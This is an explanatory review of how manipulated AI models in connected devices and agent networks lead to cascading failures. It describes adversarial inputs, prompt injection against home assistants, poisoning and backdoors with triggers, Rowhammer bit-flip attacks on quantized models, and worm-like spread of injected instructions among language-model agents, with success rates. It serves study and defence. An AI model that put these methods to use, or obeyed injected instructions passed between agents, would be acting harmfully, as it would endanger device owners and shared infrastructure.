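# How manipulated AI models cause malfunctions across networks of connected devices

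## What a deployed model does in a device network and how it can be manipulated

Many machines now contain a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to examples as well as on rules a programmer wrote. Cars use such models to recognise road signs, factories to predict when a pump will wear out, and homes to understand speech. A *deployed model* is one in use inside a device, or in a service that devices depend on. Many of these devices belong to a *device network*, a group of sensors, computers and actuators that exchange data and act on it. An *actuator* is the part of a device that acts on the world, such as a brake, a valve or the bolt of a lock. Smart homes, vehicle fleets and power grids are device networks.

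An attacker who makes a deployed model give a wrong output may affect more than the device that contains the model, because other machines use that output as input. How far the error spreads depends on how the machines are connected, which differs considerably between a house, a road and a power grid.

### One reading's path through a home

*Networks of ‘Things’* (Voas, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes any network of connected devices, such as a home's heating controller, hub and door lock, using five building blocks: sensors, communication channels, aggregators, external utilities and decision triggers. An aggregator is software that turns many raw readings into fewer, more useful ones. An external utility, such as a laptop, supplies computing, and a decision trigger determines whether anything should happen.

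In the example home, the sensor is a motion detector in the heating controller on the living-room wall. When someone walks past, the controller sends a reading to the hub over Wi-Fi. The hub feeds this reading, along with whether a resident's phone is on the home network, to a small model that outputs either "Home" or "Away". The hub then sends the output to the other devices. If it is "Home", the heating controller raises the temperature and the lock opens. The lock has no sensor of its own to detect whether anyone is there.

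Much of this is already on sale. Google's *Learn about presence-based automations*, a help page for its Home app, lists thermostats, speakers, displays and a door lock among the devices that can help sense whether anyone is home. The resulting Home or Away state starts actions on other devices. A thermostat that senses motion around the time people leave may delay the switch to Away, which changes what the lights and plugs do. The unlocking rule in the example home goes against Google's warning that automations are "for convenience only, not safety or security-critical use cases".

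A toy version of the hub's model makes the later attacks easier to follow. Suppose it computes

score = 3m + 4p − 2

where m is the strength of the motion reading, from 0 to 1, and p is 1 if the phone is on the network and 0 if not. The model outputs "Home" when the score is above zero. An empty house scores −2. A resident walking about with a phone scores 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The numbers 3, 4 and −2 are the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Real models have anything from thousands to many billions of them.

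Industrial plants arrange the same chain in layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, places models at nearly every layer. Some local controllers run lightweight models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. One or two layers up, models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert an operator. Language models mostly run higher still, in the business network. A wrong output near the bottom may go straight to an actuator, while further up a person usually sees it first and can choose not to act on it.

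### Model integrity

Security engineers usually distinguish three kinds of attack, as does NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A privacy or confidentiality attack extracts information, such as the hours when the residents are usually out. An availability attack stops a system from answering in time, for example by flooding the hub with work until it no longer responds. An integrity attack makes the model produce the outputs that the attacker wants. *Model integrity* means that nobody has altered a model, its inputs or its outputs without authority.

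Integrity attacks are the main concern in a device network because their results look normal. A false "Home" message has the same form as a true one. By contrast, a hub that stops answering is noticeable, and a designer can program the lock to stay shut when no message arrives. The three kinds of damage do overlap, and NIST lists some attacks on language models under all of them.

A burglar with a stolen password could open the same door by logging in and sending the lock an "open" command, while the model on the hub still correctly output "Away". That command would be unauthorised, the log would show a login, and changing the password would stop it from happening again. When the model has been manipulated, the hub itself sends the command, with genuine credentials and intact encryption, and the log shows a routine arrival. Changing the password doesn't help, so the owner has to restore an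 earlier version of the model or retrain it on data that somebody has checked. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case as a loss of channel integrity and the second as a loss of decision integrity, and points out that an attacker can break decision integrity without breaking any cryptography or identity check.

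Some of the best-known attacks on connected machines broke into devices without manipulating a model. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The Mirai malware took over poorly secured household devices and used them to flood internet services with traffic, and the Stuxnet worm tampered with the controllers of uranium centrifuges. Both show that attackers can turn device networks against their owners or third parties, but they aren't evidence about manipulated models because neither involved a trained model. Attackers can also combine the two methods, for example by using a stolen password to reach a model's files.

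### Where manipulation enters

The input is the most exposed place, because an attacker can often change it without touching the device. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misreads it. Suppose a cat moving about in the empty house produces a motion reading of 0.65. With no phone present, the score is −0.05 and the output is "Away". If somebody outside can push that reading to 0.70, the score becomes 0.10 and the bolt slides back. The change is tiny, but it moves the score past the point where the model's answer flips. NIST describes the standard example in the literature, in which researchers defeated a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs.

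*False data injection* means sending fabricated measurements or messages to a system that trusts them. A forged report that the phone has joined the network gives the empty house a score of 4 − 2 = 2, because the model computes correctly from a false input. Simple plausibility checks help only against clumsy forgeries. Voas notes that designers expect sensor values to fall within a certain range and may need a rule for values outside it, but a forged value inside the range would not trigger that rule.

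In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. If the hub has an assistant that summarises the day's email, a sentence hidden in one message might lead the assistant to operate the lock. Researchers have tested this on working home assistants.

An attacker can also corrupt the model's outputs by changing single bits of its stored weights in memory, which is called a *bit-flip attack*. Suppose the hub stores the weight −2 in the usual eight-bit form, 11111110. Flipping the first bit gives 01111110, which is 126, and the model then outputs "Home" regardless of the sensor readings. Not every flip changes the output. Flipping the last bit instead would turn −2 into −1, and the model would still classify the empty house as empty.

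An attacker can also manipulate the model through its training. *Poisoning* means corrupting training data or training updates so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the hub keeps learning from the residents' corrections, a run of false records that mark empty evenings as occupied would raise the −2 until an empty house scores above zero. A more careful attacker would plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The model would answer correctly except when, say, the hall lamp had just gone on and off in a certain pattern. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, since the attacker has to plant the behaviour and then show the model its trigger. This makes the attack harder to carry out, but the backdoor is hard to detect because the model behaves correctly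 on ordinary test inputs.

Training is harder to guard when many devices take part in it. In *federated learning*, devices send model updates, not raw data, to a server that combines them into one shared model. For example, a server might average the last weight from ten homes. Nine homes send −2, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends 38. The server returns the average, 2, to all ten homes, and the model now classifies every empty house as occupied. A real server would probably reject such a crude update, so attackers try subtler ones.

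Finally, many manufacturers adapt a model file from a third party instead of training their own model. The supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, may have altered the file beforehand. If the hub's maker builds its product on a presence model with a backdoor, every hub ships with that backdoor, and households are exposed even if they have done nothing careless.

Which of these entry points is realistic depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's internals. Someone who knows the weights 3, 4 and −2 can work out that, without a phone, any motion reading above two thirds will open the door. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks that knowledge and has to either try inputs and watch whether the heating comes on, or develop the attack on a similar model. Attacks developed on a similar model often work on the target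 too. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. A high success rate in a white-box experiment is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker without inside knowledge could achieve.

What an attacker can do also depends on which part of the network they can reach. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that small devices often run outdated software and that an attacker may be able to pick one up and open it. Gateways, the machines that collect data or updates from many devices, are fewer but more attractive targets, because an attacker there can poison what passes through or substitute a different model. A corrupted hub sends false information to every device behind it, so its effects spread further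 than the single false reading from a corrupted motion detector.

### Three routes from one failure to many

Suppose one of these attacks works and the hub outputs "Home" for an empty house. Other machines can then fail, or may already have failed, in three ways.

*Common-cause failure* means that many machines fail because they share a flaw, not because the failure spreads from one to another. For example, a faulty phone update could silence thousands of alarms the next morning. Similarly, ten thousand hubs running the same model would all misread the same input in the same way. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also counts cases where a component has not yet failed but has a defect that would have made it fail when needed. By that standard, a backdoor in ten thousand hubs is a common-cause event even before any hub receives the input that triggers it.

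*Contagion* is the spread of bad instructions or data from one machine to the next through their normal messages. For example, an office computer with a slow clock passes the wrong time to a second computer, which passes it to a third. In the home, the hub's false "Home" message reaches the lock the same way. The lock is not broken, but it has failed in the sense that matters in a network, because it no longer does what its owner wants.

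*Physical coupling* is a link through the physical world, such as shared road space or power lines. When one driver brakes hard on a busy motorway, the drivers behind have to brake too, even though nobody has sent them a message. If thousands of hubs turn up electric heating at the same moment, the extra load on shared power lines may cut off power even to a neighbour who owns no smart device.

People often call all of this a cascade, but safety engineers use the word more narrowly. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of an international safety standard for cars, defines a *cascading failure* as the failure of one element that then causes another to fail. It separates this from a common-cause failure, in which a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. These definitions concern the parts of a vehicle, but they also apply to networks. The test is whether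 the second machine would have failed even if the first had not. The ten-thousandth hub would have misread its input whatever the first hub did, so its failure was not part of a cascade. But the lock would have stayed shut if the hub had worked, and the neighbour would still have power if the heaters had stayed off. Only contagion and physical coupling pass one machine's failure on to another, so only they can produce a cascade in the strict sense.

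Disconnecting a compromised hub stops the problem from spreading from it but does not protect other hubs with the same flaw. Adding a second device as a check may not help either. ISO gives the example of a system that detects a fault when two temperature sensors differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the system detects nothing. Two hubs with the same model would likewise give the same wrong answer. Buying the second hub from another maker offers some protection, but perhaps less than expected, since NIST reports that certain small changes to images cause errors in models of quite different design.

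Real events tend to combine these routes. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2004 telecommunications failure in Rome that did not involve AI. A broken pipe flooded a major exchange. The water knocked out the main power supply, stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries, a common-cause failure of three supplies meant to back each other up. The failure then cascaded to other services. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, banks and post offices had delays, and the city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. The paper also cites statistics, compiled from media reports, which indicate that cascades between infrastructures are more frequent than expected but rarely reach four or five steps from their origin.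 Those figures describe power companies and telephone networks, where staff intervene, and may not hold for devices that act on each other's messages within milliseconds.

This is also why loose wording in the security literature has to be read carefully. CISA lists "cascading compromise" among the possible effects of attacks on AI in industrial plants, and Cherappa and colleagues describe poisoned models that propagate through an entire fleet. A maker that sends one bad model to every vehicle causes a very large failure without any vehicle infecting another.

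### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on manipulated models ranges from abstract to concrete. At the abstract end, the mathematical theory of spread can show when a fault dies out or grows, given assumptions about which devices are connected. Laboratory experiments corrupt actual models, on a single device or in joint training, and measure how often the output is wrong, but most don't test how that output affects a second machine. Simulations of traffic and power grids include other machines, but their results depend on how closely the simulated road or grid behaves like a real one. Experiments with teams of robots use several physical machines in one room.

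For all of these, it matters whether the researchers ran a *closed-loop test*, in which the model's outputs affect its next inputs, as in real operation. If a model misreads a sign in one frame of a recorded video, the test doesn't show what a moving car would do after the same error. The car may get a better view a moment later and recover, or it may already have braked.

Tests on products that people can buy show whether an attack works from start to finish, usually in one home or vehicle at a time. Incidents are the only evidence from outside tests, but they are the hardest to interpret because many began as accidents and the companies involved seldom publish everything they know.

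## Theory of how one wrong output becomes many failures

### An attack in several steps

A wrong output does harm only if a device acts on it, and how a device acts depends on what it was already doing. A self-driving car, for example, may use its kerb-detection model when parking but ignore it on a motorway, where an attack on that model would have no effect. An attacker who wants a particular result may therefore have to cause several wrong outputs in the right order.

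*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) treats the device as a *state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the actions that move it between them. Its example is a car with six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. In each state, the car runs certain AI models and chooses an action based on their outputs. The attacker knows the state machine but not the details of the models, so each attempt to force an action succeeds only with some probability. The attacker aims to get the car into a target state, such as "stopped", as soon as possible.

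Suppose the car is in state s and the attacker tries to make it take the action a†. The probability that its next state is s′ is

T(s, a†, s′) = α · [a† leads to s′] + (1 − α) · Σ P(a | s) · [a leads to s′]

Here α is the probability that the attempt succeeds, which can differ for each combination of state and action. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. P(a | s) is the probability that the car would take action a in state s if nobody interfered, and Σ adds up the terms for every action available in that state. The part with α covers a successful attempt, and the part with 1 − α covers a failed one, after which the car does whatever it would have done anyway. For example, if an attempt to make the car decelerate succeeds with probability 0.6, and the undisturbed car would decelerate with probability 0.1, the car decelerates with probability 0.6 + 0.4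 × 0.1 = 0.64.

Repeated choice under this kind of uncertainty is a *Markov decision process*, which standard methods can solve. The solution is a *policy*, which lists the best attempt for each state the car might be in. Choi and colleagues give the attacker a reward of 1 for the target state and 0 for any other, and shrink the reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

Suppose the car is keeping its lane and can reach an unwanted stop through either decelerating or parking. The attacker's two steps succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 through decelerating, and 0.6 and 0.5 through parking. With one try at each step, and ignoring what the car might do by itself, the chance of reaching the stop is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through decelerating and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 through parking. The attacker should therefore push the car towards parking, even though the first step is equally easy on both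 routes. Parking would still be the better route if its first step succeeded with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 is still higher than 0.12.

So the weakest later step decides where the first attack falls. This also matters for defence. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.2 would cut the attacker's best chance from 0.30 to 0.12, without any change to the models that the car uses while keeping its lane. (The paper's text has the attacker favouring the route with the smaller α, which must be a slip, since α is a probability of success.)

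The advantage shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. If a failed attempt leaves the car in the same state, the car eventually stops on both routes, after an average of 6.7 steps through decelerating and 3.7 through parking. This assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, which is often wrong, because a sticker that fails to fool a camera in one frame will probably fail in the next. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed probability is a simplification, since an attacker who can see the current input may know whether an attempt is promising. They also note that a failed attempt might cause a third action that neither side intended. The paper describes work in progress, and its scenarios are example configurations, not tests on vehicles.

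In principle the same method covers a whole network, with each state describing every machine. But ten machines with six states each have about 60 million combined states. Theories of large networks therefore leave out most of this detail and describe how many machines fail and what stops further failures.

### A flaw that every device shares

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 devices, and each device has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. In the first fleet, the devices fail independently. In the second, all the devices run the same model, and there is a 1% chance each month that something triggers a flaw in it that makes them all fail.

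| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no device fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

Both fleets have the same average failure rate, so a maker who tracks only that rate can't tell them apart. The independent fleet loses about ten devices every month, which a repair service can plan for. The other fleet's devices all fail at once, but the fleet has a 70% chance of running for three years without a failure.

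Making the fleet larger doesn't reduce the average loss per agent from a shared flaw. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves this for fleets of AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, built on one underlying model. Individual errors average out as the fleet grows, but losses from the shared flaw do not. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, also point out that a shared flaw becomes a more attractive target as the fleet grows if an attacker's gain rises with the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays fixed. The 1% in the table then no longer describes a chance event, because the attacker is looking for the flaw and will choose when to use it.

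Most real fleets lie between the two columns. If the errors of any two devices have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always fail together, then N devices are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between language-model agents that ran the same model and answered the same forecasting questions. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand to only about 1.5.

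*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other, over 18,000 tasks. When both agents ran the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Two independent agents that each failed on a fifth of all tasks would fail together on only a ninth of the tasks on which either failed. Some of the overlap could be contagion, since the second agent works from the first one's output. But the overlap fell when the agents ran different models, so sharing a model must account for part of it. Whether the different models came from the same vendor made no significant difference.

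Developing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same program without communicating, then ran the versions on a million random test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also cites a 2026 repetition of the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who found substantial common failure among 48 versions written by AI coding agents.

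Models can fail together without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because both get the easy cases right and the hard ones wrong. Fog, for example, obscures the view of any make of camera. An attacker can exploit overlapping errors whatever their cause, but a buyer needs to know the cause, because a second model helps only where the errors come from the first model rather than from conditions that are hard for both.

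### Bad messages that machines pass on

Contagion needs contact between machines, and its growth depends mainly on how many others each compromised machine compromises. Suppose each compromised machine sends a bad message to k others, and each of them accepts it and passes it on with probability p. One machine then compromises R = k × p others on average, which compromise R² more in the next round and R³ in the round after that. The number of newly compromised machines grows each round if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

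With 4 contacts and an acceptance probability of 0.3, R is 1.2. The expected total is about 32 machines after ten rounds, and it continues to rise. Lowering the probability to 0.2 reduces R to 0.8, and the expected total then never exceeds 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 machines. Raising the rate at which machines reject bad messages from 70% to 80% thus turns open-ended growth into a small average outbreak. A network just below the threshold of R = 1 can still be unsafe, since the expected total at R = 0.95 is 20 machines.

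These are averages, and a single compromised machine may have no luck even when R is above 1. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, work out the chance of an outbreak that never dies out. Let q be the probability that the spread from one machine eventually stops. This requires every one of its k contacts either to reject the message, with probability 1 − p, or to accept it and start a chain that itself stops, with probability pq. So

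q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ

and the smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer. For 4 contacts at 0.3, q is about 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance of an outbreak. An experimenter who infects one machine and watches the spread die out has therefore not shown that the network is below the threshold.

Wang and Saxena set p to the measured success rates of prompt injection against language models. These rates are upper limits on p, because a hijacked agent must also pass the text on. The most resistant model in one of the benchmarks they use, Claude Opus 4.6, followed injected instructions 10.7% of the time. If p were that high, a channel with ten readers per message would be above the threshold, and with twenty readers one compromised agent would have an 85% chance of starting an outbreak. Because the threshold depends on p multiplied by the number of readers, a tenfold increase in readers cancels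 out a tenfold reduction in p.

When a compromise can spread through more than one channel, the R values of the channels add up. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, agents can compromise each other technically, for instance through shared credentials, and also by persuasion, when one agent's message makes a harmful request look authorised. If the technical channel alone gives R = 0.8 and persuasion alone gives 0.4, an engineer who tests each separately will find both below the threshold of 1, even though together they give 1.2.

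The threshold applies only to machines that both receive and send. The lock in the example home doesn't forward the hub's false "Home" message, so the chain ends there. Harm can also spread without compromising other machines. Wang and Saxena describe this in markets, where a compromised trading agent's sales push down a price and other agents react correctly to the lower price. A search for compromised machines would find only the first agent, so Wang and Saxena argue for controls on the channel itself, such as a halt to trading.

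### Load that shifts to the machines still working

Physical coupling can spread a failure between devices that share no flaw and exchange no messages. Suppose three power lines carry 60 units each and can safely carry up to 80. If a misled controller disconnects one, the other two must carry all 180 units, or 90 each. Both are overloaded and shut down, although nobody has attacked them.

Whether one failure spreads depends on each line's spare capacity and how many lines share the extra load. If three lines each carry 60 and are rated at 80, losing one leaves the other two with 90 each, so they fail too. Lines rated at 90 would survive. So would a group of four lines rated at 80, because the remaining three would carry exactly 80 each if they shared the load evenly. In a widely used model that Motter and Lai proposed in 2002, every part of a network can carry its normal load plus a fixed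 fraction of that load. In the three-line example that fraction is a third, but the lines would need a half to survive.

A failure may spread even when a network has plenty of spare capacity in total. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) describes two extremes, one in which all the survivors share the lost load and one in which only the neighbours take it. In a row of ten lines, again carrying 60 each and rated at 80, suppose one fails and its load goes only to the two lines beside it. Each of those then has to carry 90, so it fails too and passes on an even larger load. The nine survivors had 180 units of spare capacity between them, but only 40 of those were on the two lines that had to take the extra 60. In other networks, *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) found overloads far from the original fault, because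 the flow takes a different path through the whole network.

An attacker can look for the components whose loss does the most damage. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) also treats the attack as a Markov decision process, this time for an entire simulated power grid with 38 transmission lines. A learning program chose which lines to disconnect, one at a time. Disconnecting three lines put an average of 8.6 out of service. The program could disconnect lines without first fooling a model, so the experiment measured the cascade but not how easily an attacker could start it.

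Cutting demand quickly can stop this kind of cascade. If the operator in the three-line example cuts 20 units of demand right after the first loss, the two remaining lines carry 80 each and stay in service. Customers lose 20 units instead of 180. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) gives a general condition for when the remaining components can carry the whole load, and calculates the smallest amount that must be cut when they can't.

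### Two networks that need each other

Power stations rely on a communication network for control, and the computers in that network rely on the power stations for electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; final version 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied how this mutual dependence affects a system that loses some of its parts at random.

The model has two networks with randomly placed links, and pairs each node in one with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. If the nodes are power stations and computers, removing some power stations shuts down their partner computers. That may cut other computers off from the main body of their network, so they stop too, along with the power stations that depend on them. Failures pass back and forth between the two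 networks until no more nodes fail.

Such a pair of networks is far more fragile than a single one. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a connected main body until 75% of its nodes are gone, while two interdependent networks collapse completely after losing 39%. The pair also collapses more abruptly. In a single network, the working part shrinks gradually to nothing as damage approaches the limit. In the interdependent pair, about 31% of the nodes are still working just before the limit, and slightly more damage leaves none.

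The equations show why. Let r be the fraction of nodes left after the initial damage, d the average number of links per node, and W the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

W = r(1 − e^(−dW))

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving main body. In the interdependent pair, the node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other, so the bracket is squared:

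W = r(1 − e^(−dW))²

When W is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is roughly proportional to W, so a main body of any size can sustain itself at some level of damage. But the right-hand side of the squared equation is roughly proportional to W², so halving a small main body cuts its support to a quarter, and it shrinks away. Only a large main body can sustain itself, and once the damage is too great for that, no smaller one can survive either.

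The collapse can take a long time to show. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which networks just past the limit went through many stages of losing few nodes, then suddenly fell apart. Making fewer nodes depend on the other network can prevent this abrupt collapse. The decline was still sudden when 80% of nodes were dependent, but gradual when only 10% were. Emergency power for some of the computers would reduce the dependence. The paper illustrates the theory with Italy's 2003 blackout, but its map shows a simulation on the Italian networks, not a record of which equipment failed in what order. The model assigned each computer to the nearest power station.

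Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They used data from the 2,383-node Polish grid and calculated how electricity would actually reroute after a failure. Their communication network reported overloaded lines to a control centre, which could reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. After a random loss of 5% of the nodes, more links between the two networks made the grid more robust, even when power cuts could disable communication equipment. More links did harm only in a version where generators and customers lost power the moment their communication node failed, which Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic. In the purely abstract model, by contrast, having no links was always best.

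The disagreement arises because Buldyrev and colleagues assume that a link between the networks only transmits failure, while Korkali and colleagues assume that it mostly carries commands that prevent failure. The second assumption is closer to a real grid. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, likewise conclude that a model of cascading failures must include the flow of power and that good control can contain many cascades. But the Polish study considered random breakdowns, after which the control centre still sends correct commands. If an attacker has manipulated the AI model that chooses those commands, the same links could spread the damage. The remaining protection would then depend on equipment that acts without the model, such as the relays that protect individual power lines.

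### Uneven contacts, repairs and missing numbers

Some machines have many more contacts than others, and an outbreak gradually runs out of fresh machines to infect. The contagion threshold doesn't account for either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed the spread of malicious content among language-model agents that read each other's shared work. Of the agents infected well before the end of the runs, 43% infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the new infections. R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Uneven spread makes outbreaks harder to predict from an average, but it also means that checking the most widely read agents would prevent a disproportionate share of infections. Running out of targets limits the damage too. In a large network with random contacts and an initial R of 1.2, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 31% of the machines.

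The simplest version of the threshold also leaves out people who repair the damage. *AgentWorm* (2026) adds a recovery rate, the chance that an operator or a program cleans an infected agent in each cycle. For agents with five contacts and a 5% recovery rate, the adjusted threshold number was between 21 and 32, so infection would persist almost everywhere. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, the same formula would give roughly 1.6 to 2.4. That is still above 1, and between a third and three-fifths of the agents would be infected at any time. Cleaning alone isn't enough here because a cleaned agent can catch the same infection again, so a repair that also removed the weakness would work better.

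*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks R into parts that an operator could influence: how often machines make contact, how long a compromised one stays active, and the probabilities that a message arrives, works and leaves a lasting change. It also lists ways real fleets differ from the theory, including shared servers, shared credentials and defenders who adapt. With a shared server, for example, one failure may decide the outcome of thousands of contacts, so those contacts are no longer independent.

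Theory can show that one wrong output can cause many failures, and what the result depends on, such as the product of contacts and acceptance or the spare capacity of the surviving lines. Finding out how often this happens requires measurement. The 1% in the fleet example and the 0.3 in the contagion example are invented. Nagaraj and Lee likewise call their parameters illustrative and describe fitting them to real deployments as the main unsolved problem. Experiments on actual models and machines provide some of the missing numbers, such as how often one robot accepts a bad instruction from another.

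## Experiments that alter or copy the model on a device

An attacker with access to a device can change the model inside it, or copy the model and study it elsewhere. Researchers have done both in the laboratory. They have measured how many bits an attacker has to change before a model fails, and how often an attack built on one device also works on another.

### What one flipped bit does

A device holds a running model's weights in memory as strings of bits. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes and how the string encodes the number. *ROBBIN* (2026) gives the formula for the common eight-bit format:

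weight = (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀) × Δ

Each b is a bit (0 or 1), and Δ is a scaling factor for the whole layer. Flipping b₀ changes the weight by Δ, and flipping b₇ changes it by 128Δ, the largest change a single flip can make. With Δ = 1, flipping b₇ turned the example hub's −2 into 126.

Larger models often use floating-point formats, in which some of the bits store an exponent. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number rather than adding to it. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the example of 1.5 in a 32-bit format, where flipping the lowest bit changes the number by about a ten-millionth and flipping the sign bit gives −1.5. Exponent flips can have a far larger effect, such as when flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.9 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3.1 × 10³⁸. A weight that large can swamp everything else the model computes.

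Software alone can cause such flips. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses certain rows repeatedly until charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, which may belong to a different program, and some of their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) did this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card that was running image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. One flip in the highest exponent bit of one weight cut accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. The attack took about 30 minutes per model. With 32-bit weights, none of the available flips landed on the highest exponent bit, so the damage was limited.

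### Why compressed models are still exposed

Small devices often lack the memory for floating-point weights, so manufacturers *quantize* their models, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, usually eight. Researchers regarded this as protection against random bit flips, because a single flip can then change a weight by at most 128Δ, where Δ is the gap between adjacent weight values. Quantization offers little protection against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack that reduced a quantized image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. That attack was white-box, meaning it required knowledge of the model's internals, and it needed exactly those 13 bits to flip.

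*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that has neither requirement. In the example hub's formula, 3m + 4p − 2, the 3 and the 4 multiply inputs, while the −2 is a *bias*, a number that the model adds whatever the inputs are. Quantized image and speech models store the multipliers in eight bits but usually keep the biases in 32, because this avoids rounding errors and the few biases take little space. The 32-bit format has finer steps, but it has about four billion of them, so flipping a high bit can change a bias enormously. The affected part of the model then gives its highest or lowest possible value for every input. Quantized language models also keep a few small sets of numbers at high precision, mainly those that keep values in a normal range between layers.

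Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in six quantized image and speech models to compare the effects across *tensors*, the blocks of numbers that a model stores together. The squared change in the model's output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias tensor as for a flip in a typical eight-bit tensor. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the eight-bit weights lowered it by a median of zero. Tests that flip bits at random tend to miss this difference because the eight-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in these models.

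The CoarseHammer attack flips random bits in the high-precision tensors only. The attacker needs to know the model's structure but not its weights. A run succeeded if the model fell to chance accuracy, meaning it did no better than always giving the most common answer. In the first set of tests, every chosen bit flipped on demand, an assumption called ideal placement. Each of the ten models, including four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, fell to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips, and two to four for some of the image and speech models. By contrast, 64 flips spread over all the bits left median accuracy almost unchanged in five of the six image and speech models.

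### Conditions on a real machine

Ideal placement flatters the attack, because hammering flips only a few weak cells in a memory chip and the attacker can't choose where they are. The attacker has to find blocks of memory with weak cells and then get the operating system to put the model's data on them. Suppose the attacker searches one gigabyte, which is 262,144 blocks, and each cell is weak with probability 10⁻⁸. If the attack needs one particular bit, each block offers one chance, and the probability of success is about 262,144 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.26%. If any of 1,000 bits in the block will do, each block offers 1,000 chances, and the probability becomes

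1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(262,144 × 1,000) ≈ 93%

Abumandour and colleagues calculated probabilities of 94.8% to nearly 100% for their six image and speech models. In simulations of memory this resistant, CoarseHammer reduced models to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks that search for exact bits never did.

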